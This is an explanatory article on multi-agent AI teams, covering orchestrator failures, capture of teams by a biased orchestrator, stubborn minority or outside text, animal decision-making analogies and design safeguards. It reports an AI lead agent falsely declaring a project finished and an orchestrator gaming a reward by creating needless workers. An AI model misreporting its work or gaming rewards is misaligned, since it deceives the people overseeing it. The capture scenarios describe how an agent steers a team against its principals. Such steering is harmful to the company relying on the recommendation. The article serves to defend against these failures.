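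A stronger model did help when it was free to check. When Jia and colleagues put invented facts into MetaGPT's messages, the system still solved 45.3% of its normal tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was better at comparing the messages it received with the original request. A developer who assigns checking to a strong model therefore also needs to make sure its instructions allow it to disagree.

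### Failures that start with the orchestrator

MAST, a 2025 catalogue by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, lists 14 kinds of failure in AI teams in three groups: poor specifications, misunderstandings between agents, and poor verification. An orchestrator can be responsible for any of these, since it writes the workers' instructions, passes information between them and checks what they produce. Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the misunderstandings are the hardest to fix. Developers can often improve a specification by rewriting it, but better wording doesn't help much if an agent misjudges what another agent needs to know, as when an orchestrator leaves necessary details out of a brief.

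Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failures by hand in four teams that did research, programming, web browsing and question answering, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. The orchestrator caused an average of 67.7% of the failures, by planning badly or giving work to the wrong agent. Workers caused the other 32.3%, mostly by using their tools incorrectly. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in the question-answering team, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. In other cases, it lost track of what the team had done and either repeated steps or stopped too early.

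An orchestrator can cause most of a team's failures and still reduce their number, so these figures don't mean that the teams would have done better without one. In the example at the start of this section, the orchestrator reduces failures from 20 to 14.5 and causes 9.5 of those that remain, or about two thirds. If it had caught all the workers' errors, it would have caused all the remaining failures. A large share of failures caused by the orchestrator can therefore be a sign that it is good at catching other agents' mistakes. Zhu and colleagues make the related point that dealing with workers' errors puts more strain on the orchestrator, which partly explains why it fails so often.

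Their second experiment is stronger evidence against orchestrators. They used the same seven kinds of worker on 679 tasks and changed the model that directed them.

| Orchestrator | Score for handling workers' errors (out of 100) | Steps completed correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 60.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7 | 25.1% | 11.7% |
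| Kimi K2 | 95.2 | 32.9% | 10.1% |

All four models noticed and recovered from workers' errors well, but they differed greatly in how many tasks they finished. An orchestrator can apparently check work well and still manage the team poorly. The tasks were artificial, since an AI pipeline built them backwards from known answers, and all four models date from 2025. But the same weakness could easily appear on real tasks, because noticing that a worker's search has failed is much easier than deciding what the team should do next.

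More reasoning sometimes made orchestrators worse. When Zhu and colleagues set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69% fewer tokens and the share of steps it got right rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. They suggest that long reasoning reduces the model's attention to the workers' reports and its own instructions.

They also measured how uncertain each orchestrator was about which worker to call next. If it would call worker *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its uncertainty is

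*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The entropy of the orchestrator's choice of worker, in bits, is zero when the orchestrator is sure and about 2.8 when all seven workers are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues modelled its change over time as a fading oscillation, as the orchestrator tries different workers, plus a slow rise as its context fills up. When they replaced the workers' reports with correct ones, the oscillation's starting size fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they added errors to the reports, it rose to 9.85. These results support the idea that workers' mistakes make an orchestrator's job harder. But the equation has six adjustable constants and the researchers fitted it to about six steps, so the close fit is weak evidence that the equation is right.

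Kim and colleagues' results for teams that mix strong and weak models suggest that workers matter at least as much as the orchestrator. On web research, a team of GPT-5 workers under the much weaker GPT-5 nano scored 21%, while GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano workers scored 19%. The equivalent scores were 23% and 18% for Google's models and 42% and 37% for Anthropic's. The differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, but all three comparisons favour strong workers. An all-GPT-5 team scored 34%, so using GPT-5 nano as the orchestrator still lowered the score by 13 points. Most teams would gain little by using cheaper models in either role.

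### Where to put the checks

These studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because the faults were in different places. An orchestrator can contain a worker's mistake when it has another answer or source to compare it with, as the judges in Huang and colleagues' debates did. It can't when the only report is missing or the user's instructions misled the whole team. The orchestrator's own mistakes are the most dangerous, as Xie and colleagues found when they planted errors in supervisors and workers.

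A team can benefit from checking without an orchestrator. Huang and colleagues added an inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages, and told the other agents to challenge anything that looked wrong. In the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent. A developer with a working chain may therefore do better to add an inspector than to rebuild the chain around an orchestrator.

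Checking a report again helps only if the second check uses undamaged information. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a sequential team failed all 18 runs when the worker's evidence arrived corrupted. The team succeeded in all 18 when it checked the evidence and fetched a new copy if something was wrong, but it failed all 18 when the same fault also damaged the new copy. Fetching new evidence only after a failed check also took 13% to 15% fewer requests than fetching it every time.

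For the company-car question, an orchestrator could require each report to include the rate, its start date and the address of the source. If any of these is missing, the orchestrator can open the source itself. Requiring an end date as well would catch the message that lost the words "until March", but not a complete report based on an outdated page.

An agent that checks the orchestrator's plan should see the user's original request, because an orchestrator that has misunderstood the request will probably pass on the misunderstanding in its summary. The checking agent's instructions should also come from the developer rather than the orchestrator, because GPT-5 readily stopped checking when told to.

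None of these experiments compares an orchestrator with a majority vote by the same workers on the same budget. A developer can make that comparison on questions with known answers, first with the team working normally, then with an error planted in one worker, and finally with an error planted in the orchestrator's instructions. If the orchestrator beats the vote only when a worker is faulty, its value depends on how often workers are faulty in practice.

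## How a leader or a minority captures control

Capture occurs when a leader, a minority or an outsider steers a group's decisions towards its own ends. The faulty agents described so far made mistakes that benefited nobody, whereas a captured team can do its work well and still serve the wrong party. For example, a company might ask a team of agents to choose a leasing firm for its cars, using an orchestrator whose supplier earns a commission from one of the firms. The workers could collect accurate prices, and the orchestrator could still recommend the firm that pays the commission. The orchestrator needs no desires of its own for this, because the ends may be those of whoever wrote its instructions.

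A minority of three in a team of nine agents could produce the same result by arguing for that firm, whatever the others found, until the rest gave way. Someone outside the team could do it too, because text that a worker reads can influence the orchestrator through the worker's report.

### Capture, error and expertise

A member that the others keep following may know more than they do. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* found that workers familiar with a possible nest were more likely to accept it without help from others. They therefore did a large share of the early recruiting, which influenced ants that knew less. *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* found that groups of people with an informed minority reached the best option faster and more often than groups without one, and that the informed people moved more independently of the rest.

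Experts and captors can look alike because both take little notice of the others. But the ants relied more on their own information when it was better, while a captor pushes for the same result whatever the evidence. A developer can tell them apart by swapping the names of two leasing firms in the documents and leaving the prices unchanged. An expert will then recommend the other name, because it is now on the better contract. An agent that misread a price will probably misread it again, but will change its answer when someone points out the mistake. A captured agent will keep recommending the same name.

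A group can also favour one option without anyone steering it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that when language models played a simple coordination game, their interaction could amplify individual biases, override them or create new ones. If a team always favours one firm, the developer should therefore test the agents separately and together before looking for a leader or minority that has captured the team.

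### Why a despot needs its followers divided

In Conradt and Roper's 2003 model of voting and leadership, an animal on either side should never put more effort into fighting for control than it stands to gain.

In the earlier herd of nine, whose ideal stopping times are ten minutes apart and in a different order each day, a vote makes each animal stop, on average, about 22 minutes from its ideal time. If one animal rules as a despot, it stops at its ideal time, and each of the others stops about 33 minutes from its own. The despot therefore gains 22 minutes by ruling, while each follower would gain 11 by restoring the vote. A struggle for control is worth twice as much effort to the despot as to any one follower, but the eight followers together would gain 89 minutes, so it is worth four times as much effort to them as to the despot. Conradt and Roper show that the followers' combined gain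 is always larger than the despot's, because the group's total loss is smaller under a vote.

But the followers have to act together, and each of them would do best if the others did the fighting. A despot can also find allies. Conradt and Roper suggest that several like-minded members could vote among themselves and coerce the rest, which would make the group an oligarchy. Many of the animal votes they list exclude some members. Among African elephants, for example, only adult females vote.

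An alliance is harder to overthrow than a lone despot. Suppose the nine animals always want to stop in the same order, at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 minutes. If the earliest animal rules, it stops the group at 0 minutes instead of 40, which is 40 minutes closer to its preferred time. Restoring the vote would bring each of the five latest animals 40 minutes closer to its own preferred time, so any two of them together have more at stake than the despot and could overthrow it. If the three earliest animals form an alliance and vote among themselves, the group stops at 10 minutes, and the three gain a total of 70 minutes compared with the full vote. No other animal would gain more than 30 minutes from restoring the full vote, so at least three would have to act together to overthrow the alliance.

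Animals can also leave a group. If living alone were as bad as losing 30 minutes a day, followers would leave a despot that made them lose 33 minutes but stay in a group that voted. A despot that needs company, perhaps for protection from predators, would then have to compromise. The male chacma baboon that led his group to maize could be so selfish partly because his followers had good reasons to stay with him.

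None of these limits applies to an orchestrator with ordinary workers. It doesn't need to coerce them, because they follow its instructions by design. They can't leave, and in a centralized team they can't form an alliance because they never talk to one another. Conradt and Roper's reasons for expecting few despots among animals therefore don't extend to a captured orchestrator, and any resistance to it has to come from whoever set up the team.

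### Neutral fish and the majority

Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) found in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* that uninformed members can make a group harder to manipulate, contrary to what researchers had often argued. The team simulated 11 animals moving towards one of two targets, with six preferring one target and five the other. The animals followed much the same movement rules as in Couzin's 2005 simulations.

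When the two sides had equally strong preferences (0.3 in the model's units), the group usually went to the majority's target. When the minority of five had a preference of 0.40 or more, it usually decided where the group went. Adding animals with no preference then returned control to the majority of six. This effect grew with the number of neutral animals up to a point, then slowly faded as random movement began to determine the outcome. Each result came from 20,000 runs and excluded the few in which the group split up.

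The neutral animals restored the majority's control because they had no reason to resist it. Suppose six fish are heading for a blue target and five for a yellow one, and the yellow five almost never give way. A blue fish surrounded by yellow ones may switch sides, and is then unlikely to switch back. The split soon becomes five to six, then four to seven. Suppose instead that the group also includes ten neutral fish, which follow whichever direction is more common around them. If six of them turn towards blue and four towards yellow, the split is twelve to nine, and the blue fish are less likely to be surrounded. As blue becomes more common, more of the neutral fish join it.

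Couzin and colleagues tested this with golden shiners, a small schooling freshwater fish. They trained six fish to go to a blue target and five to go to a yellow one, then added 0, 5 or 10 untrained fish, with 18 trials of each combination. Shiners already prefer yellow, so the minority had a stronger preference without extra training. With no untrained fish, the yellow minority decided where the school went. The school followed the majority more often as the number of untrained fish increased (*p* = 0.018).

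In other trials the six had the stronger preference, for yellow, and they won 12 of 18 trials with no untrained fish, 16 of 18 with five and 11 of 18 with ten. The untrained fish made no clear difference here, so they did not simply make every school less predictable. They presumably shared the natural preference for yellow, which makes their help for the blue majority more impressive. Still, the main result depends on 54 trials with one species.

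Couzin and colleagues point out that this process blocks any strong minority, even one that is right. If the five fish had known that a predator was waiting at the blue target, the neutral fish would still have helped send the school there. The process protects the majority's control, which improves accuracy only if the majority is right more often than the minority.

The protection that neutral members provide also seems to depend on members seeing what those around them are doing. In a centralized team, each worker sees only the orchestrator, so the "local majority" is whatever the orchestrator tells it. Adding neutral workers would not protect such a team from a captured orchestrator. Language models also seldom stay neutral when asked for an opinion, so a developer who wanted neutral workers would have to let agents abstain and see one another's answers.

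### When neutral members help the minority

A later model, which Andrew Hartnett developed with colleagues after working on the fish study, showed that neutral members can also strengthen a minority. In *Heterogeneous Preference and Local Nonlinearity in Consensus Decision Making* (2016), the result depends on how sharply each member responds to its neighbours. Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus decision making on a complete graph*, set out the model's equations. A member first compares the number of neighbours that favour blue, *n*₊, with the number that favour yellow, *n*₋:

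*h* = (*ωn*₊ − *n*₋) / (*ωn*₊ + *n*₋)

Here *ω* is the member's own bias. It is 1 for a neutral member. A member with an *ω* of 0.25 strongly prefers yellow, and counts each blue neighbour as only a quarter of a yellow one. The member then chooses blue with probability

*G* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*bh*) / tanh(*b*)]

where *b* sets how sharply it responds. The table gives the chance that a member chooses blue when six of its ten neighbours favour blue.

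| Response to neighbours | Neutral member | Member with a strong preference for yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (*b* close to 0) | 60% | 27% |
| Sharp (*b* = 5) | 88% | 1% |
| All or nothing (*b* very large) | 100% | 0% |

With a proportional response, a neutral member in effect copies one neighbour at random, and even the strongly biased member chooses blue about a quarter of the time. With a sharp response, the biased member almost never chooses blue. Neutral members support the majority, as in the fish experiment, when responses are close to proportional, but they support the strongly biased minority when responses are very sharp. This may be because the minority's members then almost never switch, so any neutral member surrounded by them joins them and stays.

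Language models do seem to respond to majorities along a curve. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fitted similar S-shaped curves to groups of 20 to 500 agents running Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The majority's pull stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger. But the experiment didn't test neutral agents between a majority and a stubborn minority, so it is unclear which side they would help.

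Neutral members also behave differently when only one side has a preference. Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, mixed cockroaches that preferred a scented shelter with others conditioned to have no preference. The group chose the scented shelter faster and more often when more of its members preferred it. The neutral cockroaches had no opposing majority to support. An AI team may be equally easy to lead when only one agent has a firm view.

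A member that never changes its mind is harder to deal with than one with a strong preference. *The emergence of consensus* describes a simple model of copying in which a single such member can lead a whole population, because all the others can still change. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) studied a remedy for populations stuck between two inflexible minorities in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*. With cross-inhibition, a member that hears from a supporter of the rival option becomes undecided instead of switching sides. The simulated populations could then reach a stable majority, which they could not do by copying alone. An AI agent could be told to return to "undecided" and check the evidence when another agent contradicts it.

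### Stubborn minorities among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes tests on groups of language models in which some agents never change their choice. In each round of a naming game, two agents picked at random each choose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few rounds. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a group, but the whole group soon settles on one letter.

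Once all the agents had settled on one of two letters, the researchers added a committed minority that always chose the other. Above a certain size, called the critical mass, the minority converted everyone else. In Llama 3 70B, 2% of the group, or one agent in 48, was enough to overturn one of the letters. In the older Llama 2 70B, overturning one letter took 67%. In a similar experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

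The letters themselves explain some of this range. Each model settled on one letter more often than the other, even if a single agent showed no clear preference at first. Overturning the more popular letter took a larger minority than overturning the less popular one. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups abandoned the less popular letter even when no minority opposed it. A low critical mass therefore doesn't always mean that the minority is persuasive, because the group may already lean its way.

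*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the same kind of test on twelve models. In one run, six committed agents in a group of 24 converted all the others within 162 interactions, or about 14 per agent. The researchers could estimate a critical mass for seven models, and it was 20% for two of them and at least 30% for the other five. With two more models, no minority they tried overturned the convention. A threshold measured with one model may therefore not hold for another.

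The position of the stubborn agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using records of how four older models respond to every possible memory in the game. They compared a network in which a few agents had far more links than the rest with one in which links were spread more evenly. The table gives the median critical mass of stubborn agents in each network. The last column, calculated from the networks' link counts, gives the stubborn agents' share of all places in the group's exchanges, with two places per exchange.

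| Network | Position of the committed agents | Share of all agents | Share of places in exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven links | Most connected | 3% | about 16% |
| Uneven links | Random | 16% | about 16% |
| Uneven links | Least connected | 35% | about 16% |
| More even links | Most connected | 6% | about 13% |
| More even links | Random | 13% | about 13% |
| More even links | Least connected | 15% | about 13% |

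The committed agents needed roughly the same share of the exchanges wherever they were in the network. Well-connected agents had more influence mainly because they took part in more exchanges, and each exchange with a committed agent gives its partner another reason to switch. Counting the agents that favour an option can therefore understate a minority's power, so its share of the team's messages is also worth counting.

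An orchestrator is an extreme example. In a centralized team of one orchestrator and eight workers, the orchestrator is only 11% of the team but half of the participants in every exchange. If the pattern in these large networks held in such a small team, a stubborn orchestrator would be far above the threshold. This matches the evidence that accidental errors spread furthest from a hub.

Other effects of the network varied with the model. With GPT-4o, a randomly placed minority had to make up 12% of the agents to overturn the more popular word when each agent had four links, and 17% when every agent could talk to every other. With Llama 3.1, the corresponding figures were 31% and 24%. Passaro and colleagues also used a game in which neither word is better than the other, so their results apply more directly to a choice of file format than to a disputed tax rate.

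When agents discuss opinions, a stubborn minority may block agreement instead of changing the group's overall view. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn barely changed the group's average opinion, but the share of groups that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% with one small model, and from 91.4% to 70.4% and from 100% to 83.3% with two others. A blocking minority can still gain control if a deadlock leaves its preferred option in place, or if one of its members breaks the tie.

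The difference may come from how much the members gain by agreeing. In an experiment described by Discover, participants earned money only if the whole network agreed within a minute, but some earned more for one outcome and others for the other. The minority's preference consistently won on some networks, and having "extremists" made agreement more likely. Participants who would earn nothing without agreement had a good reason to give way to those who wouldn't. The naming game also rewards agreement, so it may overstate how easily a minority would win in a team rewarded for being right.

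A minority can also change how the others argue before it changes how they vote. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that two persistently biased agents were enough to shift the opinions of neutral ones. The neutral agents came to resemble the minority more in their reasons than in their positions. A developer who watches only the votes may therefore be late to notice the minority's influence.

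Newer models may follow the majority more readily. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on a network had to agree on a colour, although some preferred red and others blue. ChatGPT 5.6-sol went against the majority of its neighbours far less often than the other models, which were older. Following the majority helps a team agree, and the neutral fish behaved similarly. But an agent that does so readily offers little protection if most of its neighbours are captured.

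A team is still vulnerable to misleading agents when one agent makes the final decision. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent consulted several others and then decided alone. Its accuracy fell as the misleading agents among them became more numerous or more capable, or gave longer arguments.

### How a judge's preferences spread

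An agent that chooses between other agents' drafts can influence those agents without arguing for anything. Liu (2026) studied this in *Contagion Networks* with three copies of a DeepSeek model. When judging answers, one copy had instructions to prefer step-by-step reasoning, another had instructions to prefer evidence, and the third had neutral instructions. The agent being judged wrote two answers to each task, each with a different one of five strategies, such as working step by step or arguing by analogy. The winning strategy's weight then rose by 8% and the losing strategy's fell by 4%, which made the agent more likely to use the winning strategy again.

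These changes add up slowly. If all five strategies start with equal weights and one beats another ten times in a row, the winner's weight becomes more than three times the loser's. The agent is still only about 1.3 times as likely to use the winner as the loser, because Liu's rule for choosing strategies evens out differences in weight. If the agent later judges someone else's work, it might pass the preference on. An orchestrator that repeatedly picks one kind of draft could also create a preference for it in workers that remember its choices.

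Liu measured how far an agent's weights moved during 20 rounds with one judge, as a fraction of their original size. The average for each pair of agents was between 0.14 and 0.30. Liu multiplied the figures for three successive steps in a chain, got about 0.013, and concluded that preferences fade quickly as they pass along it. When all three agents judged one another, their mix of strategies became 0.9% to 1.6% less varied by Liu's measure. Having three judges vote instead of using one reduced the movement in weights by about 69%.

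These results are weak evidence that preferences spread. The measure counts any change in the weights, whether or not it is towards the judge's preference. When Liu replaced the judges with coin tosses, the average movement was 0.13, compared with 0.20 for real judges, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second comparison, the coin tosses produced slightly more movement than the real judges. The panel of three produced less than either set of coin tosses (0.07 in the run that Liu reports in full), so its benefit is also hard to interpret. The effect fades along a chain largely because it is the product of three numbers below one.

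A better test would measure how much more often workers use the judge's preferred strategy, and whether they still do so after the judge is replaced. Developers can run this test on their own teams. For example, if an orchestrator favours long reports, they can check whether its workers' reports get longer from one task to the next, and whether the longer reports are more accurate.

### Limiting the damage

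Narrow permissions limit what anyone can gain from capturing a team. Agents choosing a leasing firm need to read contracts and write a recommendation, but they don't need to sign a lease or pay a deposit. Without those permissions, somebody who captures the orchestrator can produce a bad recommendation, but the company can still reject it. This protection works equally well against a biased leader, a stubborn minority and an outsider, and nobody has to detect the capture first. But if the person who receives the recommendation always approves it, a bad recommendation can do almost as much harm as a signature.

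Permissions can also stop a minority from gaining influence by talking more. A developer can give each agent one vote regardless of how many messages it sends, and limit how often an agent may repeat a claim without new evidence. An expert can still persuade the others by presenting new evidence, such as a contract that proves its point. Limiting messages whether or not they contain new evidence would silence experts as well as agents trying to capture control.

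A separate checker is useful only if the orchestrator doesn't control it. The checker should see the original request and shouldn't take its instructions from the orchestrator, just as when it checks for honest mistakes. In the leasing example, the company should also choose the checker, because the supplier earns the commission and so has a reason to pick a lenient one. The checker also needs a way to report problems without going through the orchestrator, which could ignore them.

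A person with authority to stop the team can do what a herd does when it resists or leaves a despot. The stop has to work without the orchestrator's cooperation, and should also suspend the workers and any actions they have in progress. The person also needs some information that doesn't come from the orchestrator. Someone who sees only its final recommendation is in much the same position as a worker with no link to the rest of the team. A short record of each worker's preferred firm, with links to the contracts, would show that six of the eight workers had found a cheaper lease.

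## Designs that mix shared choice with central direction

A group can share one decision among many members and leave the next to a few. When a honeybee swarm moves to a new nest, several hundred scouts choose the site, and then a small part of the swarm guides the rest there. An AI team could divide its decisions the same way. In the leasing example, independent workers could choose the firm, and an orchestrator could then prepare the paperwork without the power to change their choice.

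### How a swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, the queen and about half the workers of a strong colony leave their hive and cluster on a nearby branch. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how several hundred scouts then search separately and find a dozen or more possible homes. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, which indicates the site's direction and distance. Other scouts follow the dance, but each inspects the site for itself and dances for it only if it also judges the site good enough.

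*Decisions, decisions* (The Economist, 2009) describes a computer model in which Christian List and colleagues tested the combination of inspecting sites and sharing findings. Simulated bees that copied dances without inspecting the site chose quickly but wrongly. When the bees inspected sites but didn't share what they found, the move took far longer, which would leave a real swarm exposed.

Scouts dance more for better sites. The first dance for an excellent site may have 100 or more circuits, compared with a dozen or so for a mediocre one. Each time a scout revisits its site and returns, it dances about 15 circuits fewer. If the first dance has *D* circuits, the total over all the dances is therefore about

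*D* × (*D* + 15) / 30

A scout that starts with a dance of 90 circuits performs 315 in all, while one that starts with 30 performs 45, so a first dance three times as long leads to seven times as many circuits in total. The decline also means that a scout stops promoting its site fairly soon, unlike the committed agents in the naming game, which never stopped promoting their choice.

*Nest-site selection in honey bees* (Seeley and Buhrman, 2001) tested how well this works. On a nearly treeless island off Maine, the researchers offered swarms one roomy nest box and four cramped but acceptable ones. The swarms chose the best box in four of five trials, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they chose at random. In one trial, the swarm chose the roomy box even though scouts had found a cramped one almost four hours earlier. But five trials are too few to show how reliable swarms are,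 since the result fits a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

### How scouts object

A scout can also interrupt a dance for a rival site by butting the dancer with its head and giving a short vibration, called a stop signal. One signal seldom ends a dance, but several usually do. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, gave two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own.

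After the choice, the numbers were 185 and 210. Scouts were now stopping dances for both boxes, which probably helps gather the scouts at the cluster before the flight.

In Seeley and colleagues' model, a swarm choosing between two equally good sites gets stuck with half its scouts committed to each, even if scouts direct stop signals at all dancers alike. If they direct enough of the signals at scouts dancing for the other site, the swarm settles on one site at random, or on the better site if one is clearly better. The experiment measured who signalled to whom, but the claim that the signals prevent deadlock rests on the model.

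### Quorums, speed and accuracy

A honeybee swarm starts preparing to fly when enough scouts are at one site, even if other scouts still disagree. In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) watched four swarms and found that preparations consistently began once 10 to 15 or more bees were at one nest box. In one swarm, they began while the dancing scouts were almost evenly divided between sites. When 15 bees are at a box at once, about 150 are visiting it overall, because scouts spend most of their time at the swarm cluster.

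Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe a later experiment that delayed the quorum without making the site less attractive. The researchers put five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them and no box filled quickly. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when the site had one box.

Simulated swarms with a higher quorum chose more slowly but made fewer mistakes. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees balanced speed and accuracy well, close to the 10 to 20 at which real swarms start to prepare. The evidence for this trade-off comes from the simulation, because the field experiment changed how fast a quorum formed, not how large it had to be.

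Ants that lower their quorum in harsh conditions make the same trade-off. The Economist reports that when rock ants choose a nest quickly, the move can also take longer, because few scouts know the way and can carry the queen, workers and brood there. The ants partly make up for this by leading other scouts back along the route to the old nest. An AI team might have a similar problem if it settled on a design before most of its workers had the information to build it.

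For AI teams, the extra work that a higher quorum requires is easy to calculate. Suppose an orchestrator asks workers, one at a time, a question with two possible answers, and stops as soon as either answer has enough votes. Each worker is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Accuracy | Average number of workers asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 2.4 |
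| 3 | 83.7% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 90.1% | 6.9 |

Stopping at a quorum of five always gives the same result as a majority vote of nine, because five votes are already a majority. It needs about a quarter fewer workers on average, but takes longer than asking all nine at once. If the workers share a source, more votes may only repeat the same mistake.

### Leading after the choice, or when needed

When a site has a quorum, its scouts return to the cluster and press against the other bees while vibrating, which prompts those bees to warm their flight muscles. Warming up usually takes an hour or more, and the remaining dancers normally come to agree in that time. Their agreement matters because the flight requires more of it than the choice of site does. Swarms that took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for several sites could not fly away.

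Only the scouts have visited the new home, so a few hundred bees have to guide up to 10,000. How they do this was still poorly understood in 2006, but simulations by Couzin and colleagues suggest that such a small minority could be enough. As guides, the scouts only lead the swarm to a site it has already chosen.

Leadership can also pass to the members that most need a change. Papageorgiou and Farine reported in 2020 that after dominant guineafowl drove others from food, the excluded birds tended to lead the flock away. The dominant birds control the food but not when the flock leaves it. An excluded bird has good reason to look for another place to feed, even if it doesn't know of a better one.

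An AI worker that can't do its part of a task is in a similar position, because it may be the first to find out that the plan has failed. But other agents won't follow it as a flock would, so a developer has to write a rule that lets a blocked worker interrupt the plan.

### Anthropic's research team

In the research system Anthropic described in June 2025, the same lead agent plans the research and decides whether the workers have found enough. A separate agent matches claims in the answer to their sources. It can catch a claim without a source, but its task doesn't include judging whether the lead agent asked the right questions.

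Early versions sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question or kept searching for sources that didn't exist. Workers with vague instructions also duplicated one another's research. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each worker a clearer task and match the number of workers to the difficulty of the question.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in charge of Claude Sonnet 4 workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Part of this gain probably came from using more tokens. A single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, according to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and Anthropic found that token use was the main driver of performance. The test doesn't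 show how much of the gain came from having a leader.

### Cursor's coding swarms

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first tried giving all its agents equal status. In Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), each agent claimed a task in a shared file, which it had to lock while editing. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through only about as much work as two or three. The agents also tended to make small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

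This failure is little evidence for or against voting, because the agents never pooled their judgements. Each chose its own task, so this was a combined decision, and each then had to wait its turn. Honeybee scouts do not have to wait, because many can inspect the same site at once.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) describes the designs Cursor tried next. A team with a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge did better, but it could go no faster than its slowest worker. Cursor then gave most of these jobs to one lead agent, which became overloaded. It stopped creating workers, did tasks itself and said the project was finished when it wasn't. In the version that worked, planners split the project and gave parts of it to other planners, while workers wrote the code and reported back, including any concerns.

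Cursor also removed an "integrator" that checked and combined all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also caused delays, much like a quorum that is too high. Allowing a few errors kept the work moving, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. Lin describes the error rate as small and steady but gives no figure.

In July 2026, Cursor tested a newer swarm by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. In this version, planners make the design decisions and workers carry them out. Several reviewers then check the work, each with different information. One might see a worker's full record, another only its output, and a third only the code. When two agents' changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. Unlike the old integrator, it handles only conflicts, so other work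 doesn't have to wait for it.

Workers can object too. A worker can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. An agent can also change central code outside its own task if it leaves a note explaining why. Like the excluded guineafowl, an agent with a problem can briefly redirect the others.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) compares the old and new swarms using the same models and time limit. The table shows the runs with Grok 4.5.

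| | Old swarm (paused after about two hours) | New swarm (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Across all mixes of models, the new swarms passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, and the old ones passed 11% to 77%. Every new swarm eventually passed them all. This is good evidence that the new design as a whole works better. But Cursor changed many things at once, so the results can't confirm Lin's suspicion that the reviewers contributed a lot.

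The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the runs used between 2.6 and 14.7 billion tokens and cost $1,339 to $10,565. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. In the least expensive run, though, planning accounted for about two thirds of the cost because the planner was a more expensive model.

### Moonshot's trained orchestrator

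Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trains its orchestrator to divide work among a team instead of relying on written instructions. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the orchestrator learns by trial and error whether, when and how to split a task. The workers don't learn during this training. If they did, it would be hard to tell whether a bad result came from the plan or from the work.

Two things went wrong in training. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, and when rewarded for creating workers, it could create many without dividing the task in a useful way. Moonshot therefore used a reward with three parts:

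reward = *λ*₁ × (creating workers) + *λ*₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result counts.

Moonshot counts critical steps, which reflect how long the user waits. For each stage of a task, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes one step to create ten workers and each worker takes 20, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the team takes 201 steps in total. A team can therefore look efficient by this measure and still use many tokens.

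On broad searches, the team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. K2.5 can direct up to 100 workers, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* gives a limit of 300 for a newer version, but these limits don't show what team size works best.

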